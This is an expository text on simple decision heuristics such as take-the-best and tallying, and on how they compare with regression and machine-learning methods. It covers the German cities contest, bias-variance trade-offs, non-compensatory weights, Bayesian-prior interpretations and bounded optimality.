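A cue can decide between two cities only if one of them has the feature and the other lacks it. The validity of the cue is the proportion of such pairs in which it gives the right answer. If the city with the feature is the larger one in R pairs and the smaller one in W pairs, the validity is

v = R / (R + W).

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) calculated the validities of nine cues for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. When only one of two cities had a top-league football team, that city was larger 87% of the time, so the football cue has a validity of 0.87. The national-capital cue has a validity of 1, because Berlin is the largest city, but it is rarely useful, because only 82 of the 3,403 pairs include Berlin.

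Someone who uses take-the-best to compare two cities she has heard of:

1. looks up the most valid cue for both cities;
2. chooses the city with the feature, and stops, if only one of them has it;
3. otherwise moves on to the next most valid cue;
4. guesses if she runs out of cues.

If she has heard of only one of the cities, she uses the recognition heuristic and picks that one. If she uses tallying, she counts each city's features and picks the city with more, guessing if there is a tie. She needs to know only the direction of each cue for tallying, meaning whether the feature goes with larger or smaller cities. She also needs to know the order of the cues for take-the-best.

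The two rules can disagree, as they do with five of the nine cues here:

| Cue | Validity | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has hosted an exposition | 0.91 | yes | no | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | no | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes | no |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes |
| Features in total | | 3 | 4 | 3 |

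Take-the-best picks Essen over Bremen on the exposition cue alone, while tallying picks Bremen, by four features to three. Essen had 626,973 inhabitants and Bremen had 551,219, so take-the-best is right. But Leipzig matches Essen on all five cues, so take-the-best also picks Leipzig over Bremen, while tallying again picks Bremen. Leipzig had only 511,079 inhabitants, so this time tallying is right. No method that relies on these five cues alone can get both pairs right, because the cues don't distinguish Essen from Leipzig. Such limits help to explain why very different methods often have similar accuracy.

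### Fitting and predicting

Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and ordering them by validity isn't the most accurate for the German cities. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, quote an earlier comparison in which the best of these orders got 75.8% of the pairs right, compared with 74.2% for the validity order and 70.0% for a random one.

These figures measure fit, meaning how well a method does on the same data used to set its order or weights. The best order is by definition the one that scores highest on those 83 cities. Some of its advantage may come from accidents, such as one unusually small state capital, that wouldn't recur in another set of cities. Prediction means accuracy on cases not used to set up the method, and it matters more for most purposes.

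Researchers usually estimate a method's predictive accuracy by cross-validation. They split the cities at random into two halves, work out the validities or weights from one half, and test the method on pairs from the other. They repeat this with hundreds or thousands of splits and average the results. A method that has picked up chance patterns in the learning half will do worse in the test half.

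### The German cities contest

Gigerenzer and Goldstein's contest measured something closer to fit. They simulated people who recognised anything from none to all of the 83 cities and who knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about the cities they recognised. They created 500 people for each combination, and each person answered all 3,403 questions. When a person recognised only one of two cities, that city was the larger one about 80% of the time, a figure taken from a survey of 26 students in Chicago.

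Colleagues in statistics and economics suggested the rival methods. Weighted tallying counts each feature in proportion to its validity. Two linear models work like the two forms of tallying but also subtract points for features a city lacks. Multiple regression finds the weights that best fit the cities' populations, allowing for overlap between cues. The contest also included the minimalist rule, a simpler version of take-the-best that tries the cues in random order.

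| Method | Correct, all levels of knowledge | Correct, all facts known about recognised cities |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Minimalist | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Weighted linear model | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Unit-weight linear model | 62.1% | 62.2% |

Gigerenzer and Goldstein declared take-the-best the winner because it tied for accuracy and used less information, an average of 5.9 pieces per question compared with 20 for the integrating methods. The top four methods did not differ enough in accuracy to matter in practice.

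The two linear models lost because they often chose a city the person had never heard of over a familiar one. Most German cities lack most of the features, so the models marked many familiar cities down too far. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made both models pick the familiar city in such pairs, the whole gap disappeared, so the loss had little to do with how the models weighed evidence.

Regression set its weights using the true populations of all 83 cities, and take-the-best used the true order of the cues, so the contest didn't test prediction. The result shows that a rule can ignore most of the information and lose almost no accuracy, but it doesn't show that the rule would do well on cities it hadn't learned from.

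Even the order of the questions could decide which strategy won. Take-the-last starts with the cue that settled the previous question. In an early run, the computer paired the largest city with all the others, then did the same for the next largest, and so on. A cue that had just favoured a large city therefore usually favoured it again, and take-the-last won by about ten percentage points. After Gigerenzer and Goldstein shuffled the pairs, it scored 64.5% and finished behind take-the-best.

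### Stronger rivals on the same cities

The statistical methods in the 1996 contest were all either regression or approximations to it. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, brought in standard methods from machine learning and cognitive psychology:

- **Nearest neighbour** finds the most similar pair of cities it has already met and copies the answer.
- **An exemplar model** does the same with all the earlier pairs, giving more weight to similar ones.
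- **A small neural network** had nine inputs, two hidden units and one output.
- **C4.5** builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the cues.

Each method learned from a share of the comparisons and then answered all of them. Take-the-best beat the other methods when the share was small, and did almost as well as they did when it included most or all of the comparisons. Chater and colleagues concluded that the city task is a poor way to distinguish between methods.

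Their design, if anything, favored the rivals. The test included the pairs that the methods had learned from, which helps methods that remember examples. They also tuned the exemplar model by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best test score. So take-the-best's lead on small samples deserves some weight. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report a similar pattern from proper cross-validation. When the learning sample was small, take-the-best nearly always beat tree-building methods on the remaining cities.

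But take-the-best's lead depends on which methods it is compared with. Chater and colleagues mention simulations from 1999 by the psychologists Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin, in which two other methods beat take-the-best on small samples of the same cities. One was another exemplar model, and the other was ridge regression, which pulls its weights towards zero so that they respond less to accidents in the sample. Ordinary regression lacks this protection and is known to do badly with few cases, so beating it on a small sample is a modest achievement.

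### Twenty data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein took the contest to 20 data sets, with questions about homelessness, house prices, professors' salaries and how long mammals sleep, among other things. They used cross-validation, learning from half of each data set and testing on the other half, 1,000 times over. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, give the average accuracies:

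| Method | Cues reduced to high or low | Cues as full numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 65% | |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | |

Take-the-best beat regression by three points when each cue was recorded only as high or low. Reducing a temperature or an income to two values removes detail that regression can use, and the two methods tied when both had the full numbers. Naive Bayes, which combines all the cues by probability theory as if they were independent pieces of evidence, did better than take-the-best on the reduced cues.

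The tie is still striking because take-the-best matched regression while using hardly anything but the most valid cue. Two objects rarely have the same value on a numerical cue, so with full numbers the rule nearly always stops at its first cue. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, conclude that simple heuristics perform comparably to more complex methods, particularly on new data. "Comparably" fairly describes these figures, though people sometimes cite them as if simple rules had won outright.

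### Learning from a handful of examples

Juslin and Persson also objected that take-the-best is simple only after someone has ordered the cues. Ordering nine cues by checking each one against every pair of German cities takes 9 × 3,403, or 30,627, comparisons. If the rule needs all this work, it is less frugal than it appears.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested how accurate the methods were after learning from only a few objects. They used 19 of the 20 data sets and let each method learn from between two and ten objects, repeating this 5,000 times for each sample size. With two objects, tallying was slightly ahead. With three to ten, take-the-best using full numerical values was the most accurate method, by more than five percentage points on average. Its accuracy reached 74% after seven objects, close to the 76% it reached after learning from half of each data set. Regression using full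 numerical values needed nine objects to overtake tallying.

So few examples can't reveal the true order of the cues. With up to eight objects, take-the-best usually misplaced all three of the most valid cues, but how closely its order matched the true one had little to do with its accuracy. Its accuracy depended much more on whether it had the directions of the cues right. It got a cue's direction right about 60% of the time with two objects and about 80% of the time with ten.

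Şimşek and Buckmann worked out how fast a direction can be learned. Suppose a cue gives the right answer in a proportion p of cases when someone uses it in the right direction, and that she has a probability e of having inferred that direction correctly. Her chance of answering a new question correctly is

p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e).

Suppose a cue, used in the right direction, gives the correct answer with probability p = 0.8. After one informative example, a learner has the right direction with probability 0.8, so her chance of answering correctly is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After three examples, if she goes with the majority, she has the right direction with probability 0.896 and answers correctly with probability of about 0.74. Her accuracy can never exceed 0.80, so most of the possible benefit comes from the first few examples. For any cue, one example is enough to reach at least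 about 83% of the best accuracy the cue allows.

This calculation assumes that the examples are independent and that the two objects differ on the cue, which are the best conditions for quick learning. Someone who meets many pairs that don't differ on the cue will take longer to learn.

### Sixty-three data sets

In their own contest, Şimşek and Buckmann compared the rules on 63 data sets, from sport and medicine to computer science, with between 13 and 601 objects in each. Their rivals were logistic regression, which predicts the probability that one object beats the other, and CART, another method for building decision trees. After learning from half the objects, the methods scored as follows on the other half:

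| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

With this much data, the complex methods beat take-the-best by only 0.4 points. Even a rule that picked one cue and guessed whenever that cue didn't help was only 1.3 points behind logistic regression. When the methods learned from very few pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate.

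Şimşek and Buckmann also tried ordering the cues by choosing each new cue for how well it does on the pairs that the earlier cues leave undecided. This "greedy" order takes account of overlap between cues, which take-the-best ignores. It fitted the data better than take-the-best and almost as well as the best possible order, but on new data both scored 74.3%. In 35 of the 63 data sets, take-the-best did better than the greedy order at some sample sizes and never did worse.

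The task in all these contests is to judge which of two objects ranks higher, but simple methods can also do well at predicting a quantity. In *Simple Regression Models*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2017) compared methods on 60 real data sets. Simple models routinely beat state-of-the-art regression models. One of the successful simple models was equal-weights regression, which gives every cue the same weight, much as tallying does.

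Together, these results suggest that which method wins depends more on the size of the sample than on any general advantage of simple or complex methods. With a few examples, tallying and take-the-best often beat methods that must estimate many weights. With half a data set to learn from, the differences are small and tend to favour the complex methods. The machine-learning rivals in the pairwise contests are also modest by current standards. Chater and colleagues' network had two hidden units, and CART builds a single tree, whereas current methods often combine hundreds of trees or start from a model that has already learned from many other data sets. A narrow result against CART is therefore weak evidence of how take-the-best would do against current methods.

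### What the organisers choose

People do much of the thinking before a contest begins, when they choose the cues. Those who chose the nine cues for German cities already knew which facts about a city tend to go with its size. The choice of cues can also change a rule's answers. With the five cues in the table of cities, tallying wrongly ranked Bremen above Essen. With all nine, it ranks this pair correctly, because Essen also has a one-letter licence-plate code and lies in the industrial belt, but it now wrongly ranks Leipzig above Bremen.

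Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested what happens when nobody supplies the cue directions by asking 50 students in Berlin to guess them for 51 cues in ten of the data sets. The students were right 67% of the time. In seven of the data sets, take-the-best scored 65% using an individual student's guesses, close to the 68% it scored after learning from half the data. In the other three, where intuition was a poor guide, it scored 42%, worse than chance. In one of these three, on accidents on stretches of highway, lower speed limits went with more accidents, the opposite of what a student might reasonably expect.

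The data sets aren't a random sample of the decisions people face, so an average over them doesn't show how often simple rules succeed in life. Şimşek and Buckmann drew on textbooks, statistical software and data-mining competitions, among other sources, and someone had usually chosen the variables because they seemed relevant. The contests also overlap. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reused 19 data sets from the 1999 study, and most of Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 came from two earlier studies. Cross-validation doesn't test how well a method predicts when the world changes, because the training and test data come from the same source at the same time.

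Scoring by pairs counts all mistakes equally. Putting Bremen above Essen is one error, and so is putting a town of 100,000 above Berlin. This scoring may have put regression at a slight disadvantage in 1996, because its weights were chosen to estimate populations but it was tested on rank. Gigerenzer and Goldstein noticed late on that regression did a little better when it was fitted to the cities' ranks instead.

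The choice of competing models matters most for the larger dispute. Chater and colleagues point out that multiple regression isn't a standard of rationality. It assumes that the effects of the cues add up, an assumption that is often false and that nobody derives from the axioms of probability. Regression is a useful tool, but outperforming it doesn't show that a rule outperforms Bayesian reasoning. They also argue that the success of take-the-best needs explaining, and that probability theory is the natural place to look for an explanation.

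Gigerenzer and Goldstein made a narrower claim, which this criticism does not refute. They offered the contest as proof that a method can be accurate without obeying the classical norms, which requires only one example. The minimalist rule is a good example. Because it picks its cues at random, it can rank Essen above Bremen, Bremen above Leipzig and Leipzig above Essen, yet it finished only about one point behind the leaders. A person who cares only about the proportion of correct answers would lose very little by tolerating such circular rankings.

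For their contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed that people use take-the-best, without testing this, and counted the rule's few look-ups as an advantage. Chater and colleagues reply that looking up cues one at a time saves effort only if memory retrieves them one at a time. In perception and speech, the brain seems to combine many cues at once and very quickly. And if several methods are about equally accurate, their accuracy can't show which one a person is using.

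## Mathematical explanations of when simple rules win

Regression can arrive at almost any set of cue weights, including the equal weights that tallying uses, yet tallying predicted better on some of the small samples in the computer contests. Part of the explanation is a standard statistical result that splits a method's error into bias, which is systematic error, and variance, which is sensitivity to the sample the method learned from. The environment explains the rest, because for many pairs of options nearly any sensible set of weights leads to the same choice.

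### Bias and variance

Suppose the house seller wants to know how long houses in her area take to sell. The true average is 50 days, though she doesn't know this, and individual sales vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 days. She could average the four recent sales she has records of, or she could believe a neighbour who always says 47 days.

If many sellers each averaged a different set of four sales, their estimates would scatter around 50. A method's bias is the gap between the truth and the average of its estimates over all the samples it might have learned from. Its variance is the average squared distance between its estimates and their average. The seller's method has no bias, and its variance is 10²/4 = 25. The neighbour's method has a bias of 3 days and no variance, because he gives the same answer whatever the records show.

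Together, bias and variance determine the expected squared error. Let t be the truth, x the estimate from one sample and m the average estimate. Then x − t = (x − m) + (m − t). Squaring both sides and averaging over all samples gives

E[(x − t)²] = (m − t)² + E[(x − m)²],

which is bias² plus variance. The cross term disappears because x − m averages to zero. So the seller's average has an expected squared error of 25, and the neighbour's figure has an error of only 9.

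More sales records reduce her error but not his. With n sales, her error is 100/n, which is 9.1 for eleven sales and 8.3 for twelve, so she becomes more accurate than him at twelve.

She could also mix the two figures. If she gives her own average a weight of w and his figure a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is 25w² + 9(1 − w)². This is smallest when w is 9/34, or about 26%:

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
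|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four sales | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Always 47 days | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixture with 9/34 on the data | 4.87 | 1.75 | 6.62 |

The mixture beats both, but to find the weight of 9/34 she has to know that the neighbour is off by 3 days. If she also knew the direction of his error, she could work out the exact answer.

These figures are for estimating the average. If she wants to predict how long her own house will take, the error also includes 100 for the variation between houses, which no method can remove. The first two methods then have errors of 125 and 109, so the neighbour's advantage is much smaller in proportion. This is one reason why very different methods can have similar accuracy in prediction contests.

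### A wrong curve that predicts better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the same trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and higher degrees allow more bends. Higher-degree polynomials fitted their own samples more closely. The error in predicting other days, however, fell until degree 4 and then rose, because the more flexible curves had also fitted chance variation in the sampled days.

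Nobody knows the true curve for London, so Gigerenzer and Brighton also invented a place whose temperatures followed a curve of degree 3, plus noise. This let them calculate bias and variance separately. A degree-2 curve is biased because it can't match the true curve however much data it is fitted to, while a degree-10 curve can match it and has no bias. With 30 observations, the degree-2 curve still predicted better.

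Tallying resembles the neighbour in this respect. Once a person has settled the cue directions, tallying uses the same weights for every sample, whereas regression estimates new weights from each one. Tallying therefore has low variance almost by construction, but whether its bias is also low depends on the environment.

### What changes when answers are right or wrong

The contests didn't score methods by squared error. They counted correct answers about pairs, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the simple sum of bias² and variance doesn't hold for that kind of scoring. Jerome Friedman showed in 1997 that bias and variance then combine by multiplication. In 2000 Pedro Domingos published a more general formula, which the encyclopedia gives as

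error = bias² + β₁ × variance + β₂ × noise.

For squared error, β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, and the formula reduces to the familiar one. They can take other values under other scoring rules.

The sum does not hold because variance adds errors when a method usually gets the answer right, but removes them when it usually gets the answer wrong. In the German cities example, a method that uses only the five cues in the earlier table must treat Essen and Leipzig alike. Suppose it ranks both above Bremen after learning from 70% of possible samples, and below Bremen after the other 30%. Essen is larger than Bremen, so the method is wrong about that pair 30% of the time. Leipzig is smaller than Bremen, so the method is wrong about that pair 70% of the time. A steadier version that always ranked both cities above Bremen would make no errors about Essen, but it would be wrong about Leipzig every time.

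Bias can also be harmless. A method that puts Essen at 900,000 inhabitants and Bremen at 600,000 is far off for Essen but still ranks the two cities correctly. So a crude rule may compare quantities well even if it estimates them badly. The squared-error formula explains how ignoring information can help, but it does not directly give the number of percentage points tallying should gain when the task is to compare pairs.

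### When the weights don't matter

A linear rule, such as regression, multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. It picks option A over option B if

w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + wₖ(Aₖ − Bₖ) > 0,

where A₁ is A's value on the first cue, and so on. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, asks when someone could make the same choice while knowing less about the weights.

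The simplest case is dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. If house A is larger, newer and closer to the station than house B, A scores higher under any set of positive weights. Tallying also picks A, as does take-the-best with its cues in any order, so a person needs to know only the direction of each cue.

If she also knows which cues matter more, she can settle further cases by cumulative dominance. Şimşek's example is two piles of coins:

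| | Dollars | Half-dollars | Ten-cent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Pile B | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Running total, A | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Running total, B | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Pile A doesn't dominate, because it has fewer half-dollars. But its running total is higher at every step, so it must be worth more. Someone could reach this conclusion knowing the coins' order of value but not what each is worth.

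### Weights of 4, 2 and 1

Take-the-best stops at the first cue that tells the options apart, so its danger is that later cues would have reversed the decision. With some weights this can't happen. Suppose the right weights for predicting a house's price are 4 for having a garden, 2 for a garage and 1 for a nearby station, and that a house either has each feature or doesn't. A house with only a garden scores 4. A house with both of the others but no garden scores 3. The later cues can't make up for the first, so researchers call such weights non-compensatory. The general condition is that each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it:

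wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ.

If this holds and every cue takes only two values, a rule that checks the cues in order of weight and stops at the first difference always agrees with the linear rule. With numerical cues, the two rules can disagree. If garden size is the cue with the most weight, the first rule would choose a house whose garden is one square metre larger, even if the other house were far better in every other way.

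The condition is stricter than necessary for most purposes. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 break it, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. But two houses can differ on three yes-or-no cues in only 13 ways, ignoring which house comes first. The stopping rule gives a different answer from these weights in just one of them, when one house has the garden and the other has both the garage and the station.

A similar condition links take-the-best to probability theory. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a 2006 result by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon that applies when cues are independent pieces of evidence. A cue with validity v has odds of v/(1 − v) of being right, and take-the-best is optimal if each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all the later cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton state this with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For example, cues with validities of 0.9, 0.75 and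 0.6 have odds of 9, 3 and 1.5. Since 9 is more than 3 × 1.5, and 3 is more than 1.5, using more of these cues could not improve on take-the-best.

The German city cues don't meet this condition. The exposition cue has odds of about 10, while the football and state-capital cues together have odds of about 22. Anyone who treated the cues as independent would therefore wrongly rank Bremen above Essen. The cues aren't independent, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the rule's success with German cities needs another explanation.

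### How common these conditions are

Şimşek looked for the conditions in 51 real data sets on subjects from sport to ecology, with between 12 and 601 objects and between 3 and 21 cues each. She first trained a linear rule on each one. Then she counted the pairs that a simpler rule would have settled in the same way, both with the original cues and with numerical cues cut into high and low at the median. The averages were:

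| Share of pairs in which… | Original cues | Cues cut to two values |
|---|---|---|
| one object dominates | 25% | 51% |
| one object cumulatively dominates | 58% | 87% |
| the first cue that differs gives the linear rule's answer | 83% | 93% |

(The dominance figures also include the pairs in which the two objects come out as equivalent.)

Strictly non-compensatory weights were rare. In 32 of the 51 data sets, fewer than 1% of the trained linear rules had them. Yet the first cue that differed gave the same answer as the linear rule in 93% of pairs, roughly what one would expect from the example with weights of 4, 3 and 2.

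Picking the dominating object, and guessing when there wasn't one, gave 77% as many correct answers as the linear rule with the original cues. But the linear rule was right about 79% of the time, so tossing a coin for every pair would have given roughly 63% as many. The other two conditions did better. Following cumulative dominance gave 91% as many correct answers as the linear rule with the original cues and 98% with the two-valued ones. Deciding on the first cue that differed gave 94% and 98%.

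Reducing each cue to two values made the simple rules look better partly because it made the linear rule worse, lowering its average accuracy from 79% to 74%. Şimşek also took the cue order and directions from the linear rule after training it. As she notes, her results show that simple rules can imitate a linear rule in these environments, but not that a person would imitate it successfully if she had to find the order and directions herself.

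These findings mostly concern bias rather than variance. They suggest that excluding most linear rules, and keeping only those that stop at one cue, adds little systematic error. This makes it easier for a rule with low variance to outperform the others.

### Ignoring information when thinking is free

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that heuristics often involve no loss of accuracy, although people usually defend them as giving up some accuracy to save time and effort. In their account, there is typically a point beyond which more information or computation makes predictions worse, so a mind would gain nothing from complex strategies "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero". By "ignoring information" they mean leaving out cues, weights or the dependencies between cues, and they don't claim that leaving out more is always better.

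Their best evidence concerns dependencies between cues. In 2006 Brighton repeated the comparison that Chater and colleagues had run on the German cities, but tested the methods only on cities they hadn't learned from. Take-the-best now beat every rival at every sample size. When he switched it to the greedy order, which takes account of overlap between cues, its accuracy dropped to the level of its rivals. On Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets, however, the two versions were equally accurate once they had learned from half the objects, so the difference on the German cities may be larger than usual.

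To find out why the simpler order can win, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which they knew the true relationship between cues and outcomes. In the first, the cues were uncorrelated with one another and their validities were non-compensatory. In the second, every cue was correlated with the outcome as strongly as possible, but some cues distinguished between objects more often than others. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment. It did worse than the greedy version in the first and better in the second, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both.

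Take-the-best lost in the kind of environment where theorems guarantee that it can reach the right answers. Those theorems apply to someone who already has the right cue order. They don't show how quickly she will find it, or how much her order will change from one sample to the next.

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that simple rules should do best when observations are few and noisy, since variance is then the larger part of the error. The arithmetic supports this, but it also supports any other method that accepts some bias to reduce variance, including methods that ignore nothing. Ridge regression, one of their own examples, still uses every cue. The seller's mixture did something similar by giving her records a weight of 26% rather than none.

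### Tallying as an extreme prior

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) agree that heuristics can beat ordinary regression, but deny that this is because throwing information away helps. They argue that ordinary regression does badly because it includes no prior expectations and so overfits small samples, while heuristics do well because they amount to strong prior expectations that are roughly right.

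A Bayesian seller begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she expects before seeing the data. Suppose her prior for the average selling time is a bell curve centred on 47 days with a standard deviation of 3. Under Bayes' rule, she gives her four records a weight of 3²/(3² + 25), or 9/34, the same as in the best mixture. If she narrows the prior, the weight on the records falls. When the standard deviation is zero, which statisticians would call an infinitely strong prior, she ignores the records and says 47 like her neighbour. With a very wide prior, she uses only the average of her own records.

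Parpart and colleagues do the same with cue weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

(squared error on the sample) + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

This is equivalent to giving each weight a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which becomes narrower as θ increases. Their half-ridge model also assumes that the learner already knows the direction of every cue, for example that a higher league position never makes a football team less likely to win. The model therefore cuts off the half of each bell curve on the wrong side of zero.

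As the prior becomes stronger, every weight shrinks towards zero. Shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't affect any choice between two options, so only the ratios between the weights matter. If η is the standard deviation of the bell curve before the cut, then

the average of wᵢ/η approaches √(2/π), or about 0.8,

for every cue i, whatever the sample contains. All the ratios therefore approach 1. The learner ends up giving every cue the same weight in its known direction, which is tallying. Another common type of penalty, the lasso, leads to the same limit, so the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the prior.

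Parpart and colleagues then tried 21 prior strengths on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. They trained the model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and had it predict the rest, repeating this 1,000 times for each sample size. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set at every sample size.

Tallying also did worse than the model with the weakest prior, which is close to ordinary regression except that the weights can't take the wrong sign. This suggests that when regression does worse than tallying on small samples, the main reason is often a weight with the wrong sign. This fits the earlier finding by Katsikopoulos and colleagues that the cues' directions matter more than their order. Parpart and colleagues took the directions from the full data sets, including the test pairs, which gave the half-ridge model an unrealistic advantage. But tallying had the same advantage,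 so the comparison between them is fair.

### Take-the-best as an extreme prior

Take-the-best needed a different model, because a prior that makes all weights equal can't produce a rule that relies on one cue. Parpart and colleagues started from the fact that take-the-best and tallying both judge each cue on its own and ignore how the cues overlap.

Their second model makes a separate copy of the outcome for each cue. It predicts each copy from all the cues, but the prior penalises every weight except the one that links a copy to its own cue. With no penalty, every copy gives the same prediction as ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, each cue predicts only its own copy, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. The football cue, with a validity of 0.87, would get a weight of 0.74. The model chooses according to the copy with the largest output. If the cues only record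 which option is better, that copy belongs to the most valid cue that distinguishes the options, so the choice matches take-the-best. If the model instead counts how many copies favour each option, it matches the version of tallying that learns cue directions from the sample.

With 10 or 20 pairs to learn from, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets and tallying beat it in 11, so the familiar advantage of simple rules remains. Parpart and colleagues report that intermediate priors again did best in all 20 data sets, though in their appendix they say only that the peak was "usually" in the middle for the take-the-best version.

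This second derivation is less convincing than the first. In the half-ridge model, tallying follows from the prior alone. In the second model, the prior removes the overlap between cues, but Parpart and colleagues add the step of relying on a single cue separately. They also acknowledge that the model is misspecified, because it treats one outcome as several. So they have shown that take-the-best and regression can be the two ends of one scale, but not that a Bayesian with some reasonable belief about the world would use take-the-best.

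They also claim, more generally, that more information can only help a correctly specified Bayesian model. Like Good's principle about free evidence, this holds only when the benefit is calculated with the learner's own probabilities.

### Who sets the strength of the prior?

A defender of heuristics can answer that an intermediate prior is best only for someone who knows how strong to make it. Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths across the whole range and identified the one that did best on the test pairs, rather than having their models learn it. They note that the best strength may vary from one domain to another. The best of the 21 can't do worse than the two at the ends, which behave like tallying and regression. It could have tied with them, and it always won, which shows that the samples contained useful information that tallying discarded, but not that anyone could have found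 the right strength in advance.

The seller has the same difficulty. Over many samples, the gap between her four-sale average and her neighbour's figure averages 3 days, with a standard deviation of 5 days. She therefore can't tell from four sales whether he is 3 days out or exactly right.

But she needs only a rough idea of how reliable he is, which she could get by checking what he has said about other streets. If she gives her own records a weight of 9/34, the mixture beats both her average and his figure as long as his real error is between 2 and 6.5 days. It is a bad choice only if his error is much larger. At 10 days, the mixture has an expected squared error of about 56, compared with 25 for her own average.

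Experience with similar problems may help with cue weights too. For their second model, Parpart and colleagues found that the best strength was roughly the same whether the model learned from 10, 20 or 115 pairs. This suggests that the right strength depends mainly on the kind of problem, so someone could learn it from earlier problems and reuse it.

Statisticians can also use cross-validation to set the strength of the penalty from the sample. Şimşek chose the penalties for her linear rules this way. Without them, the rules' average accuracy was 1.17% lower on the original cues and 0.51% lower on the two-valued ones, although the penalties improved accuracy by as much as 19% in at least one data set. However, her rules learned from nearly all the available objects, and a prior matters least when there is plenty of data. With only ten pairs, there would be little data to hold back for cross-validation.

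In *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020), Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love offer a way to make the choice of strength less important. Ordinary ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero, which is a strange thing to expect of cues that someone chose because they seemed relevant. They pull the weights towards those of a heuristic instead, by minimising

(squared error on the sample) + θ × (squared distance from the heuristic's weights).

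For tallying, the target is equal weights, with their directions estimated from the sample. For take-the-best, the target is a series in which each weight is double the next, such as 4, 2 and 1. The result stays close to the heuristic if the sample is small or the penalty is heavy, and can move away from it with more data.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this on the same 20 data sets, with 50 pairs to learn from. Under heavy penalties, ordinary ridge regression fell towards the accuracy of guessing. The models with heuristic targets stayed accurate at every penalty strength, because even the heaviest penalty only turned them into a reasonable heuristic. When the researchers instead used an arbitrary target, made by shuffling the weights from ordinary regression among the cues, the model's worst results were poor. The heuristic targets gave the same robustness when the models classified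 478 breast tumours as malignant or benign.

This weakens the counter-reply a good deal, because a person who can't judge the right strength loses little by getting it wrong. It also gives heuristics a more useful role than Parpart and colleagues' argument might imply, as a starting point the learner can revise.

She still has to choose which heuristic to start from. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare this to a Bayesian's problem of choosing a prior. With few data there may be no way to test the choice, although in their results it made little difference whether they used tallying or take-the-best. Anyone who just uses tallying also faces this problem. She doesn't have to set a strength, but only because she has already assumed that the cues deserve equal weight and that no evidence should change her mind.

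These results don't settle what people should do with limited time and memory. Parpart and colleagues set such limits aside in their proofs, and they leave open whether a brain could run the intermediate models. If it can't, heuristics may be the best approximation available, and the older defence of them as a way to save effort would apply again. If it can, people who seem to use take-the-best may be using a more sophisticated method that usually gives the same answers.

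## Theories that count the cost of thinking

A method that predicts slightly better than take-the-best may be a poor choice if it takes an hour longer to run. Some theorists therefore keep expected utility as the standard but deduct for the time and effort spent deciding. On this view, a heuristic can be the best choice for someone with little time, even if a slower method would be more accurate.

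### From search costs to the best program

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, was one of the first to raise the issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in reducing both. Simon had made a similar point in 1947. Both kept expected utility as the standard in these early writings. In 1969 Tversky accepted the more awkward consequence that a method that sometimes violates transitivity may be better once the difficulty of comparing options is taken into account.

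Stigler's model of the used-car buyer counts the cost of information, but the buyer still works out his stopping point for free. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this gap by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine does better in the same environment:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

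V is the average utility that machine M achieves in environment E when it runs program l. Slow thinking lowers V even without a separate penalty for time. Suppose a house seller has ten minutes to answer each offer. A program that takes an hour to calculate the exact value of waiting is useless to her, so the rule "accept the first offer of $15,000 or more" has a higher V. On a machine ten times as fast, the calculation takes six minutes, and the program that does it might have the higher V.

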